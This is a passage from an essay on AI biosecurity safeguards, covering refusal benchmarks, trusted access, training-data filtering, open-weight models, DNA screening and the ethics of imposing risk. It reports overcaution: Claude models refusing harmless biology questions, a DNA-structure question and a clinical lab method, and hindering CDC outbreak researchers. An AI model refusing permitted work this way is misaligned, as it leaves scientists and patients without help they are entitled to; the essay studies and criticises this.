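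Nobody has measured $s$. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) argues that only a tiny fraction of the tens of millions of published biomedical articles could help someone cause a catastrophe. That is probably true, but those few articles could still account for a large share of the lives saved.

### When the dangerous work is the useful work

For people who work on infectious disease, $s$ may be close to 1, because vaccine designers and attackers want much of the same knowledge. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that restrictions on Anthropic's Claude interfered with CDC researchers who were trying to use information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak, when delay could do real harm. The article also reports that OpenAI's leaders have hesitated to block biology questions on a large scale because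 people in public health and drug discovery depend on the answers.

In BioTIER, a set of 542 test questions from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, Marshall and colleagues deal with this overlap by sorting biology into three tiers instead of two. The top tier is a narrow group of topics with catastrophic potential. They would remove these topics from training data and have models refuse to discuss them with anyone except a few specially vetted safety researchers. The middle tier covers dual-use research, including ordinary techniques such as measuring how much of a pathogen a sample contains, and they would open it to verified scientists whose institutions oversee them. The bottom tier covers harmless biology and basic questions about dangerous subjects, which they think models should always answer.

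The middle tier exists because a vaccine researcher and an attacker can ask the same question, and a filter that checks only the question has to treat them alike, however good it is.

### Refusals and filters

Developers can train a model to decline certain requests, or run separate programs called classifiers that check each question and answer and block the risky ones. Marshall and colleagues asked 52 models each question ten times. On the 398 questions from the top two tiers, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Most models answered more than 98% of the 144 harmless questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused risky questions most often, answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%.

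Those two models' mistakes clustered near the boundary between harmless and risky subjects. Ten of the 24 harmless themes are deliberately close to that boundary, so an average biologist would get far fewer refusals than these figures suggest, while a virologist might get more.

Stricter filters don't always make a model much less useful. Between May and July 2026, the refusal rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the risky questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answer rate on harmless questions changed by no more than about two percentage points. Usefulness seems to fall steeply only when a developer tries to block nearly every risky question.

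The release example, with 22,500 added deaths a year at stake, gives a rough idea of what that last stretch is worth. The estimate assumes that each model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless questions equal the shares of harm and benefit its filter removes, and that Gemini wrongly refuses 2% of harmless questions. Gemini's looser filter is then better than Sonnet's only if the unrestricted model would save more than about 23,700 lives a year.

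But refusal rates are a poor measure of harm prevented. Marshall and colleagues recorded only whether a model gave a substantive answer, not whether the answer was correct or would have helped anyone. They also did not test how models respond to persistent users. Their scoring counts every refusal of a middle-tier question as correct. Many of the people who ask such questions are scientists who need the answer, so the benchmark leaves out what may be the largest drawback of a strict filter.

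In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick complain that Claude's filters are both strict and erratic. One Claude model refused a test question about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses in the same week. Quick, a molecular biologist, then asked several models to research a laboratory method that helps clinicians find microbes in patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models all answered, and Quick graded the answers between 60% and 85%, with Opus 5 at 75%. This is one question, graded by the person who wrote it, so it is weak evidence about which model is best. But the refusal clearly wasted a researcher's time without keeping information from anyone, since the other models answered.

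Even school biology can set off a broad filter. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) reports complaints on X that Anthropic's Fable 5 had refused questions about butterflies and mitochondria. According to the model's notice to users, its safeguards were "intentionally broad right now", which let Anthropic offer stronger abilities sooner. If the alternative was a later release, the broad filter may have been justified, since blocking, say, a fifth of useful biology for three months loses less benefit than withholding the whole model for that time. The argument gets weaker the longer the filter stays broad.

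### One malicious user in a million

Very few people want to cause an epidemic. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet Transformer notes that the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history is still the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Because would-be attackers are so rare, most of the people that even an accurate filter blocks will be legitimate users.

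Suppose a model has ten million users, ten of whom are malicious. If a filter catches all ten but also blocks 1% of the harmless users, it wrongly blocks about 100,000 people.

$$\text{share of blocked users who are malicious} = \frac{10}{10 + 100{,}000} \approx 0.01\%$$

About 9,999 of every 10,000 people the filter blocks are harmless. If it wrongly blocked 0.01% of the 10 million harmless users instead of 1%, it would still block 1,000 of them, or 100 for each malicious user.

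The filter could still be worth using. If each of the ten malicious users had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people, blocking them all would prevent 25,000 expected deaths, or one for every four harmless people blocked. Most people would accept having a question refused if it saved a quarter of a life on average. But a blocked request is almost no evidence of bad intent, so a company that closed accounts or called the police on that basis would be wrong nearly every time.

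Repeated use makes the problem worse. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless questions, someone who asks 50 a month has about a 40% chance of at least one refusal, if errors are random. In practice, errors depend on the subject, so a historian may never see one, while a virologist whose work is close to what the filter blocks may run into the same refusal every day.

A small team could review the flagged users. At ten minutes each, checking 100,010 people would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly nine people working for a year. But a reviewer who sees only the conversation may be no better than the filter at telling a vaccine researcher from someone pretending to be one.

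### What vetting changes

Under trusted access, the decision to answer depends on who is asking as well as what they ask. Suppose everyone the filter blocked can apply for vetted access, and the vetting approves 95% of the harmless applicants and one of the ten malicious ones.

| | Harmless people still blocked | Malicious people still blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 100,000 | 10 |
| Filter and vetting, everyone applies | 5,000 | 9 |
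| Filter and vetting, half the harmless users apply | 52,500 | 9 |

Vetting removes 95% of the mistakes but loses 10% of the protection. In the first calculation in this section, if sensitive work provides 20% of the benefit and vetted scientists can still do four-fifths of that work, the total loss of benefit falls from about 21% to just under 5%. The last row of the table is a reason for caution, though, because many researchers will not fill in forms and wait for approval before asking a question.

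Righetti's figures allow a rough test of the other assumption, that safeguards remove 90% of the added harm. In the scenario with AI help, attacks rise from about 8 to 57 per 1,000 years, an increase of 49. If only people with doctorates in laboratory biology could get the help, the increase would be about 6. Restricting the help to this group would therefore remove about 87% of the added attacks, close to the assumed 90%.

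That estimate assumes that nobody else gains access and that no other model offers the same help. Checking qualifications also admits the group that Righetti considers most likely, per person, to attempt an attack and succeed. Marshall and colleagues list related problems, including shared passwords, uneven oversight between institutions, and the difficulty of verifying intent rather than identity. Monitoring vetted users would help, and they are few enough to make this feasible.

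Vetting also tends to favour people at well-known institutions. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, asks developers to use transparent and consistent criteria so that responsible users elsewhere can qualify. In an interview with RAND, Steph Guerra points to human genome data as a precedent. Scientists apply for access, which protects the privacy of people who gave samples without preventing research.

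### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also remove dangerous material before training, so the model never learns it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as effective against some abilities, but warns about expense, filtering errors and damage to data quality.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured some of these drawbacks by training small language models with and without text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. For the final stage, they also tried passing the flagged documents to a classifier that could keep harmless ones, which cut the share removed from about 9% to 5%. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models did much worse on questions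 about biological threats, but the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

The word "unrelated" matters because the stricter filter must have removed a great deal of harmless writing about disease, since dangerous material can't make up 8% of the internet. A doctor in an infectious-disease ward might notice the loss, though a lawyer would not. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes removing short passages instead of whole documents, because models can learn an ability from a few sentences in an otherwise harmless text.

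The same method works on biological design models, which learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of words. The developers of two well-known ones, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left many viral sequences out of the training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training protein models of several sizes with and without viral data. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and a ranking that perfectly matched laboratory results scored 1.

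| Gain in score from the smallest model to the largest | Viral proteins | Other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| Trained without viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.231 |

Filtering would cause essentially no loss for someone designing an industrial enzyme, but a vaccine researcher would lose nearly two-thirds of the improvement from building a bigger model. Most of the measured loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and the loss for several other families was slight or uncertain. Filtering may therefore be a weaker safeguard than the average loss suggests, and much of the research it hinders may be on HIV.

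Developers can reduce this loss by keeping two versions of a model. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use sensitive knowledge that someone supplies, so a company could give only trusted users a version connected to a restricted library. Maiwald and colleagues describe another technique that confines the sensitive knowledge to a small part of the model, which the developer can delete from the public version.

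Others want to control the data. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at NTI, supports managed access to human-pathogen data that people could use to train high-risk models. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra calls for large new projects to produce the biological data needed to cure diseases, with the most sensitive datasets open only to legitimate scientists. Axios points out that restricting public data could slow science. Restrictions would slow it least for data that nobody has collected yet, since no one's work depends on it and no copies are in circulation.

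### Models that anyone can download

Refusals, vetting and monitoring all depend on the developer running the model, so it can't enforce them after publishing the weights. Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models and found them nearly as capable as the best closed ones. Marshall and colleagues found that even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the risky questions.

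Openness has benefits. Researchers can examine an open-weight model and repeat one another's experiments on it, and a hospital can run one without sending patient records to a company. Openness also spreads control of an important technology more widely. Users of closed models depend on decisions they have no part in. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic abruptly disabled Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 in June 2026 after a US export-control order. An outbreak team that relied on either model would have lost access to it, while an open-weight model would have kept working. Constantinides and Quick got their answers from open-weight models for less than a dollar each.

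Most of these benefits have little to do with dangerous pathogens. An open-weight model with very little knowledge of them would still be useful to the hospital and most researchers, so removing data about them from training is the natural safeguard for open release. O'Brien and colleagues found that this withstood tampering far better than safeguards added after training. In biological design models, however, Maiwald and colleagues found that the protection does not last once the weights are public. No known safeguard would let a developer publish a model with dangerous abilities and count on removing 90% of the added harm, so the decision to release a model depends on how capable it is beforehand.

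Open-weight models also make the safeguards on other models less effective. The least restrictive model in the BioTIER tests answered 95% of the risky questions, and Marshall and colleagues observe that a strict refusal policy matters much less if a comparable model will answer. They cite an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that estimate is right, safeguards on a closed model mostly delay access to risky answers, and the delay helps only if somebody uses it to build other defences.

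### Screening orders and catching outbreaks

Some defences work whichever AI model an attacker has used. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. For most biologists, this means some paperwork and an occasional delay, although people who study the listed pathogens will have more paperwork and longer or more frequent delays.

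The Belfer Center notes that screening is not mandatory across the whole private market in the United States. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that fixed lists will not be enough once people can easily design new organisms. But providers can improve their screening. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a Microsoft team found and fixed a weakness in existing checks.

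A provider also can't easily tell what a sequence is for. Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, propose that design software keep a tamper-evident record of how a user arrived at each sequence, which the provider could inspect. They consider the technology mature. The harder problems are that nobody runs the shared system this would need, few institutions have staff to read the records, and the burden would fall unevenly on researchers, since a large company could probably absorb it more easily than a small university laboratory.

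Detection and response come later still, and they take almost nothing away from legitimate users. In Righetti's model, they reduce the chance that a release becomes an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does. A vaccine factory is just as useful against a natural outbreak, so it can be worth building even if no one attempts an attack. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* lists a new Moderna vaccine plant at Harwell among the past year's achievements. In the United States, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for investment in AI for disease surveillance, diagnosis, treatments and tracing the source of an attack. These defences cost public money and take years to build, and people will still die before a response begins.

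### RAND's nine layers

RAND (2026) combined these measures into a nine-part strategy in August. Three parts restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one expands the screening of customers and materials. Three aim to deter attackers through early warning, rapid response and attribution (identifying who was responsible). The other two monitor how people use AI models and share warning signs between companies and governments.

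Several mediocre layers of safeguards can together stop as many attackers as one excellent layer, but they help less if the same people can get past all of them. Suppose 90% of would-be attackers are lone amateurs and 10% belong to a well-funded group. Each of four layers stops 60% of the amateurs who reach it but only 10% of the well-funded attackers. Then 2.6% of the amateurs and 66% of the well-funded attackers get through all four, or 8.9% of attackers overall. An analyst who assumed that each layer stops 55% of the attackers who reach it, the average across both groups, would expect only 4.1% to get through.

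In this example, about three-quarters of the people who get past all four layers are well funded. RAND's strategy accounts for this difference in resources by restricting information and materials to stop individuals, and by using the risk of getting caught to deter states and large groups, which can work around restrictions.

Sharing warning signs could also ease the base-rate problem. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises RAND's argument that signs which look ambiguous to each company can form a pattern when combined. Suppose the ten million users in the earlier example could be checked for three independent warning signs, each present in 90% of malicious users and 1% of harmless ones. Checking for one sign would flag about 100,000 harmless people. Requiring all three would reduce that to about ten, while still flagging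 about seven of the ten malicious users.

However, real warning signs are not independent. A vaccine laboratory asks sensitive questions, orders viral DNA and buys specialised equipment, so it would show all three warning signs. The shared system would need a way to identify legitimate laboratories, which vetting could provide. The system would also hold a detailed record of what thousands of scientists are working on, so researchers would have reason to ask who can read it.

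RAND acknowledges that some of the layers will take years to build and that several are much less effective if the United States acts alone. It doesn't estimate how far the whole strategy would reduce the risk, so a risk manager can't yet include that reduction in a calculation.

### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

Most safeguards reduce some of the benefit along with the risk. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab aims to increase the benefit while reducing the risk, by giving powerful models to people who work on outbreak detection and vaccines before attackers can make full use of those models. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reports that the government will spend £65 million on countermeasures against pathogens, in addition to the lab's £100 million.

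According to the government's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI will provide the lab with £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits and technical support. Both will also give it trusted access to their models. The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee. Its staff should therefore be able to ask questions that filters would block for ordinary users, with an institution accountable for them.

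A small reduction in epidemic deaths would justify the lab's cost. The lab will have up to £300 million, counting the companies' contributions in full. HSE's guidance for chemical sites uses £1.65 million per death, so the lab would have to prevent about 180 deaths to justify that sum. Righetti's baseline implies 3,750 expected deaths a year worldwide from deliberate epidemics. Cutting those deaths by 1% would justify the cost in about five years, before counting natural outbreaks.

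The government announced the lab only in October 2026, so we don't yet know whether it will manage even 1%. Companies that sell the models contribute two-thirds of its resources, and credits are cheaper to give than cash. Better vaccines also don't prevent the first infections, and tools built for defence can be dual-use. Still, the lab's scientists will have trusted access, so they could compare restricted and unrestricted models on real vaccine problems and measure how much the safeguards hinder the work.

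## When is it fair to expose people to a risk they did not choose?

Suppose the safeguarded release in the earlier example saves 47,500 lives a year through better drugs and adds 2,250 expected deaths a year from attacks. The net gain of 45,250 lives a year is clearly favourable, but it leaves out who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it. The people who die in an attack may not be the people the drugs save, and the developer asked neither group. A farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot and will never be able to afford the drugs bears roughly the same added risk as the developer's chief executive.

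### Voluntary and involuntary risk

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate from accident statistics how much risk people will accept. He plotted the risk of death from various activities against their monetary benefit, and took the levels of risk society had settled on as a sign of what it found acceptable. His best-known result, quoted by Otway and Cohen (1975) in *Revealed Preferences*, is that the public seems willing to accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones, such as those from electric power. Starr also suggested that the acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit.

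Otway and Cohen reworked the same data, and neither figure held up. The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards bring no benefit, so the position of that point was arbitrary. Without it, involuntary risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit, while voluntary risk rose with the power of 1.8. The two curves cross, so no single ratio, such as 1,000, relates them. The inputs were also uncertain. Starr put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but another plausible method gave about $100. Many people would also call driving and flying voluntary.

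Even with a better fit, accident statistics would show only what risks people put up with, which may not be the risks they find acceptable. Someone who lives beside a power station and can't afford to move has not accepted the risk in the way a skier has. Fischhoff and other psychologists therefore asked people directly, having 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, rate 30 activities and technologies. The members generally thought the current risks were too high, and they saw little connection between an activity's risk and its benefit. But the level of risk they said they would accept rose with the benefit. Starr was probably right that people will take more risk for more benefit, but existing risk levels don't show how much more.

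*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) argues that death statistics also leave out things people care about, such as whether they can control a risk and whether the benefits go to those who bear it. The added risk from an AI model does badly on both counts, since people can't avoid an epidemic by not using the model. Regulators make some allowance for choice. HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, who have at least accepted the job. That factor of ten is a convention, but it is easier to defend than Starr's factor of 1,000.

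### What the total leaves out

People who would judge a release by its total effect on deaths have a serious moral argument. They count everyone equally, wherever they live, and can point out that rejecting a release that would prevent more deaths than it causes means more people die.

In *Gain-of-Function Research*, Selgelid uses an invented example to question whether a slightly lower number of expected deaths is worth a small chance of a far deadlier pandemic. Without a certain bird flu experiment, there is a 10% chance of a natural pandemic that kills 100 million people, which makes 10 million expected deaths. With the experiment, expected deaths fall to 9.66 million, which favours going ahead, but the experiment also brings a 0.06% chance of a pandemic that kills 2.5 billion.

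Another difficulty is that the research would kill some people while saving others. The experiment cuts expected deaths from natural pandemics from 10 million to 7 million, but it adds 2.66 million expected deaths from accidents and misuse, for a net saving of 340,000 lives.

In *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, the legal scholar Keating (2018) appeals to the separateness of persons. Someone who has a painful operation now to avoid worse pain later benefits from it themselves, but a person who dies so that others may live gets nothing in return. Keating also gives avoiding harm priority over providing benefits. In Selgelid's example, even a slight priority reverses the result. If a death that the research causes counts as 13% worse than one it prevents, the experiment should not go ahead.

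In the AI example, the priority would have to be far stronger to rule out the release, which saves 21 times as many people as it kills. Someone could fully accept Keating's objection and still approve the release, unless they think no number of lives saved can justify causing a death.

### A right not to be put at risk

That stricter view usually holds that people have a right not to be put at risk without their consent. If it is wrong to poison people, it seems wrong to impose a chance of poisoning on them. But under a strict right of this kind, no one could drive down a street until every resident had agreed.

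The right not to be exposed to a risk could lapse when the probability of harm is small enough. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* objects that nobody has proposed a credible way to set the limit, and that it is implausible to set it without considering the benefits. The problem is worse when many people are exposed. If the limit were a one in 10 million risk of death per year, a company could expose all eight billion people to that risk for a publicity stunt, even though about 800 of them would be expected to die each year.

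Hansson proposes a different solution, which Selgelid discusses at length. Under this proposal, everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override it if the exposure belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that "works to the advantage of the individual risk-exposed person". Driving can pass this test, because my neighbour and I put each other at risk with our cars but both benefit from being able to drive to work.

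Whether an AI model passes depends on what counts as the system. If the system is this one model, the farmer gets nothing and the release is unfair. If it is science and technology as a whole, the farmer has probably benefited from vaccines, and almost any release would pass. Selgelid doubts that even the whole system is fair to everyone, and worries that a strict fairness requirement could rule out research that helps the vast majority. He prefers a softer version, in which imposing a risk is more acceptable the more fairly the system treats those exposed. Developers will prefer to define the system as widely as possible, so the narrow definition is a more useful check on them.

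The narrow reading is also less demanding than it sounds. Suppose all 47,500 lives saved are in rich countries, which have 1.2 billion people, and the seven billion people in poorer countries get nothing. If the deaths from attacks are spread evenly, about 1,900 of the 2,250 occur in poorer countries. The release then fails Hansson's test for most of humanity. But if 4% of the benefit went to the poorer countries, they would gain about as many lives as they lost. Even if every attack death happened there, 5% would be enough. Breaking even is a low standard for a fair system, and an average gain doesn't guarantee that each person gains. Still, the unfairness in this example comes mostly from who gets the medicines, and correcting it would take a small part of the benefit.

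### Before the event or after it

Contractualists, many of whom follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, judge an action by whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits it. They compare individual people's complaints with one another instead of adding them up. They disagree over whether to measure a complaint about a risk before or after anyone knows who will be harmed.

Slovic and colleagues mention that a single takeoff or landing shortens a passenger's life expectancy by 15 minutes on average, but nearly all passengers lose nothing and a few lose decades. Each passenger's complaint about the risk is trivial if we judge it before the flight, but enormous for those who died if we judge it afterwards.

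Whether contractualists judge a risk before or after its outcome is known can decide a case about AI. Suppose releasing a model would give 20,000 people with a fatal disease an extra one-in-ten chance of survival, saving 2,000 of them, but would add 2,250 expected deaths from attacks across the world. Release would then be expected to cause 250 more deaths than it prevents. Contractualists who judge beforehand would still favour it, because withholding the model would deprive each patient of a 10% chance of living, while sparing everyone else a risk of about 0.27 in a million. The patient's complaint is more than 300,000 times as strong. Contractualists who judge afterwards would compare a patient who dies with a person who dies in an attack, and neither has the stronger complaint.

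Judging a risk beforehand, by each person's chance of dying, lets a developer justify a very large number of deaths by spreading the risk thinly. Even 225,000 expected deaths a year, spread across the world's population, come to only about 27 in a million per person. Judging it afterwards, by the harm to those who die, can be far too strict. It seems to forbid air travel, because a plane will eventually kill somebody on the ground for the benefit of its passengers.

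An attack also differs from air travel because there will probably be no victims in a given year. A contractualist could discount the victims' complaint by the chance that there will be any victims, but that would bring the view much closer to expected-value reasoning. The patients' case is therefore strongest when they are few and already ill, and the added risk to everyone else is tiny. It is much weaker for a general promise that AI will cure diseases someday, because that benefit is spread as thinly as the risk.

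### Extending the Nuremberg Code to the public

The Nuremberg Code dates from the 1947 judgment against Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. Its first requirement is that people in an experiment consent voluntarily. In 2015 Nicholas Evans, Marc Lipsitch and Meira Levinson argued that other parts of the Code should also protect the public from dangerous pathogen research, although members of the public are not research subjects. As Selgelid summarises the argument, such research should go ahead only if it benefits society, if no safer method would bring the same benefits, and if the expected benefits exceed the risks. Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson drew the same conditions from the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research ethics.

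These conditions apply naturally to AI models. If vetted access would bring the same benefit as open release, the second condition rules out open release, even if its benefits exceed its risks. In *Risks, Benefits, and Ethics in Gain-of-Function Studies*, the law professor Dresser quotes Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson's observation that there are many alternative ways to prevent and mitigate influenza. A developer could similarly ask whether a narrower model would be enough.

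The main difficulty is consent. A volunteer in a drug trial can read about the risks and refuse. Dresser lists people to whom researchers might owe notice or a chance to consent, starting with laboratory workers and the clinicians who would treat infected people and ending with the general public. Researchers can ask the first few groups, but nobody can get individual consent from the public, which includes nearly everyone an AI model puts at risk.

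Selgelid suggests that a community's consent, reached through public deliberation, could replace individual consent. This is better than no consent, but a person who loses the vote remains exposed to the risk, unlike someone who refuses to join a trial. If we extend the Code to the public without its consent requirement, we therefore have a reason to apply its other conditions more strictly than we would for volunteers, because a volunteer may knowingly accept a risk for the good of others and the public has had no chance to.

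Scientists have their own claim to freedom, which some have taken very far. In 2005, *Science* published the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus after the members of the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity unanimously voted for publication. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, report that the journal's editor said he would have published it even if the board had voted against it. Evans et al. think that scientific freedom cannot justify every risk to the public. But they also warn against letting officials censor research on a simple cost-benefit judgement, because repressive governments routinely defend censorship by pointing to the dangers of what they suppress.

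### Selgelid's eight principles

The table applies the eight principles of Selgelid's graded framework to the choice between giving vetted users access to a biology model and publishing its weights. Selgelid did not consider this choice himself. The verdicts in the last column are rough.

| Principle | A project is more acceptable if | Which form of release does better? |
|---|---|---|
| Research imperative | It addresses an important question | Equal |
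| Proportionality | There is good reason to expect an answer, and benefits that exceed the risks | Vetted access, unless it loses much of the benefit |
| Minimisation of risks | No safer research would do as much good, and the researchers take reasonable precautions | Vetted access |
| Manageability of risks | People could control the harm if something went wrong | Vetted access, which the developer can withdraw |
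| Justice | Risks and benefits are shared fairly, and people who suffer harm get compensation | Unclear, because open weights reach poorer laboratories |
| Democracy | The decision reflects the public's values and attitude to risk | Neither, without public involvement |
| Evidence | Decision-makers have good data on risks, benefits and public values | Vetted access, because the developer can study how people use the model |
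| International engagement | Other countries accept it and take part in the decision | Neither, without agreement abroad |

Selgelid gives no formula for trading one principle against another, and doubts that any could be justified. This limits the framework when an option does well on some principles and badly on others. But here, vetted access does at least as well on every principle except perhaps justice, so the comparison depends mostly on whether the developer can vet and support scientists in poorer countries. If it can, there is little need to weigh the principles against one another.

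### Answering for someone else's choice

A developer might still object that the attacker, not the company, would do the killing. The doctrine of double effect is one traditional way to assess harm that people foresee but don't intend. It permits an act with a bad side effect if the act is not wrong in itself, the person intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good outweighs the bad. The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke, whose work Selgelid discusses, gives the example of a driver who swerves to avoid a crowd and kills a pedestrian.

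Uniacke points out that the driver is nearly certain to kill the pedestrian and would do so directly, whereas a scientist's work harms people only if someone else decides to misuse it, which may never happen. She still concludes that scientists are morally responsible for harms they both foresee and enable, and must therefore keep the risk as low as they can.

Even when an attacker acts freely, the developer's responsibility depends on how specific a warning it had and how much of a burden acting on it would have placed on the developer and on innocent users. A shopkeeper who sells a knife to a man who has just threatened to stab his neighbour is more responsible for a stabbing than one who sells kitchen knives to strangers. Either buyer would be choosing freely to stab someone, but the first shopkeeper had a clear warning and could easily have refused. A developer that ignores an account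 its own staff have flagged is more like the shopkeeper who was warned, while one that answers ordinary biology questions from millions of people is more like the one who sells to strangers.

The attacker can be fully to blame for an epidemic while the developer is also seriously at fault for leaving out a cheap safeguard, because blame is not a fixed amount to divide between them.

A regulator has even less reason to discount the harm, because protecting people from other people's crimes is a large part of its job. Blaming the attacker does not make the people at risk any safer, but a regulator that counted deaths from attacks at half weight would let the developer in the release example drop the safeguards once the model saved 202,500 lives a year, instead of 405,000.

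### The taboo on biological weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of biological weapons in war. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, also bans developing, producing and stockpiling them. Its preamble describes their use as "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". Neither treaty makes an exception for a weapon that would kill only a few people, or for one that might save lives by ending a war sooner, so expected deaths alone cannot explain the bans.

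Part of the taboo's value is practical. If revulsion is one reason so few people attempt an attack, anything that makes these weapons seem ordinary could lead more people to try. That harm belongs in the estimate of willingness that Righetti calls $R$. A risk manager who adds it again as a separate moral harm is counting it twice.

Many people also think that spreading disease on purpose is wrong in a way that the number of deaths doesn't capture. A person who dies of cancer is just as dead as one who dies in an attack, which is a good reason not to count one death from an attack as ten deaths from disease. But taking part in an attack is still wrong, so a developer should refuse to help someone who says they want to make a biological weapon, even if the same help is on the internet and the marginal risk is zero.

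The taboo against biological weapons does not justify refusing to help a vaccine researcher. The Biological Weapons Convention restricts pathogens according to purpose, so a laboratory may keep a dangerous one in quantities justified by protective or other peaceful work. In Article X, the Convention's members also agreed to exchange materials and scientific information for peaceful uses as fully as possible. Although the treaty supports restricting biological AI, governments that restrict it too broadly could therefore conflict with Article X.

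### Who falls ill, and who gets the medicine

Nobody can know in advance which people an epidemic would hit hardest. COVID-19 killed mostly older people, but the 1918 influenza killed unusually large numbers of young adults. People with poor access to hospitals and vaccines would probably do worse, though, and they also tend to get new medicines last. At the 2014 symposium on gain-of-function research, the bioethicist Alta Charo said the research would disproportionately benefit richer people and richer countries, where health care is better.

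Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, suggests classifying people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or decide on it, and then looking for troubling combinations. For a new biology model, the result might look like this:

| Group | Exposed? | Benefits? | Decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's executives | Yes | Yes, including financially | Yes |
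| Patients in rich countries | Yes | Yes, if new drugs work | No |
| People who can't get new medicines | Yes, often with worse care | Late or never | No |

The last row is the most troubling, because these people are exposed without benefiting or deciding. The first row is a milder worry. Executives have more reason to be careful than the owner of a distant chemical plant, because a pandemic would put them at risk too. But they also earn money from taking the risk, and would probably get better care in a pandemic.

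Selgelid's principle of justice includes compensation for people who are harmed, which would be close to impossible after an epidemic. The dead can't receive it, their families might never be able to show that an AI model had helped the attacker, and the damages could be larger than any company could pay.

Paying people in advance looks more feasible. At $8.75 million per death, the added risk from the safeguarded release comes to about $2.40 a year for each person on Earth. But sending eight billion small payments is hardly practical, and a charge on the developer, like the one Farquhar and colleagues propose, would not help the farmer in Malawi if a rich country's treasury kept the money. It would be better to spend the total, roughly $20 billion a year, on clinics, outbreak detection and vaccine supply in the countries that would otherwise gain least. That would compensate people in kind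 and reduce the harm from any attack.

### The patients who wait

Withholding a model can also expose patients to a risk they did not choose. Suppose a regulator holds back a model that would have brought an ALS treatment forward by two years. A woman with ALS may die because of the delay, even though she had no say in the decision.

Supporters of the restriction can reply that delay merely fails to help her, whereas an attack would harm its victims. This reply has some force when a company decides for itself, since few people would say that a developer wrongs ALS patients by choosing to build something else. It is weaker when a government prevents a willing developer from supplying scientists who want to help her, because the government is then blocking help, as it would be if it stopped a lifeboat from leaving harbour. The government might have a good reason to stop the boat, for instance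 if the crew could bring back a deadly infection, but it would owe the people in the water an explanation and should look for another way to rescue them.

She can agree to take an untested drug because most of the risk is hers, but she can't agree to a higher risk of an epidemic on behalf of eight billion other people. Her claim is strong, but like the farmer's, it can't decide the matter by itself.

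Patients like her are also easy to overlook. Hansson imagines three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five of the 1,000 people exposed to it. The first causes a liver cancer that hardly anyone gets otherwise, so everyone can tell who the victims are. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0% to 1.5%, so researchers can detect the increase but can't tell which patients would have been healthy. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%, and nobody can distinguish the increase from chance. Societies spend much more to save identifiable people than "statistical" victims, which Hansson notes is hard to defend, since the suffering seems to be the same.

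People who die because a treatment came late are usually like the third group, while the victims of an attack would be easy to see. A risk manager who gives the attack more weight because its victims are visible is treating visibility as morally relevant.

The ethics of quarantine suggests a better way to treat patients who lose out when a restriction protects other people. Selgelid lists conditions that writers on public health have proposed for confining people. There should be evidence that the measure works, officials should use the least restrictive effective measure, and those confined should have compensation and a right of appeal. Some writers also require a stronger justification for confining people who are already among the worst off. Selgelid applies these ideas to people whom research puts at risk, but they fit patients who lose out from a restriction at least as well.

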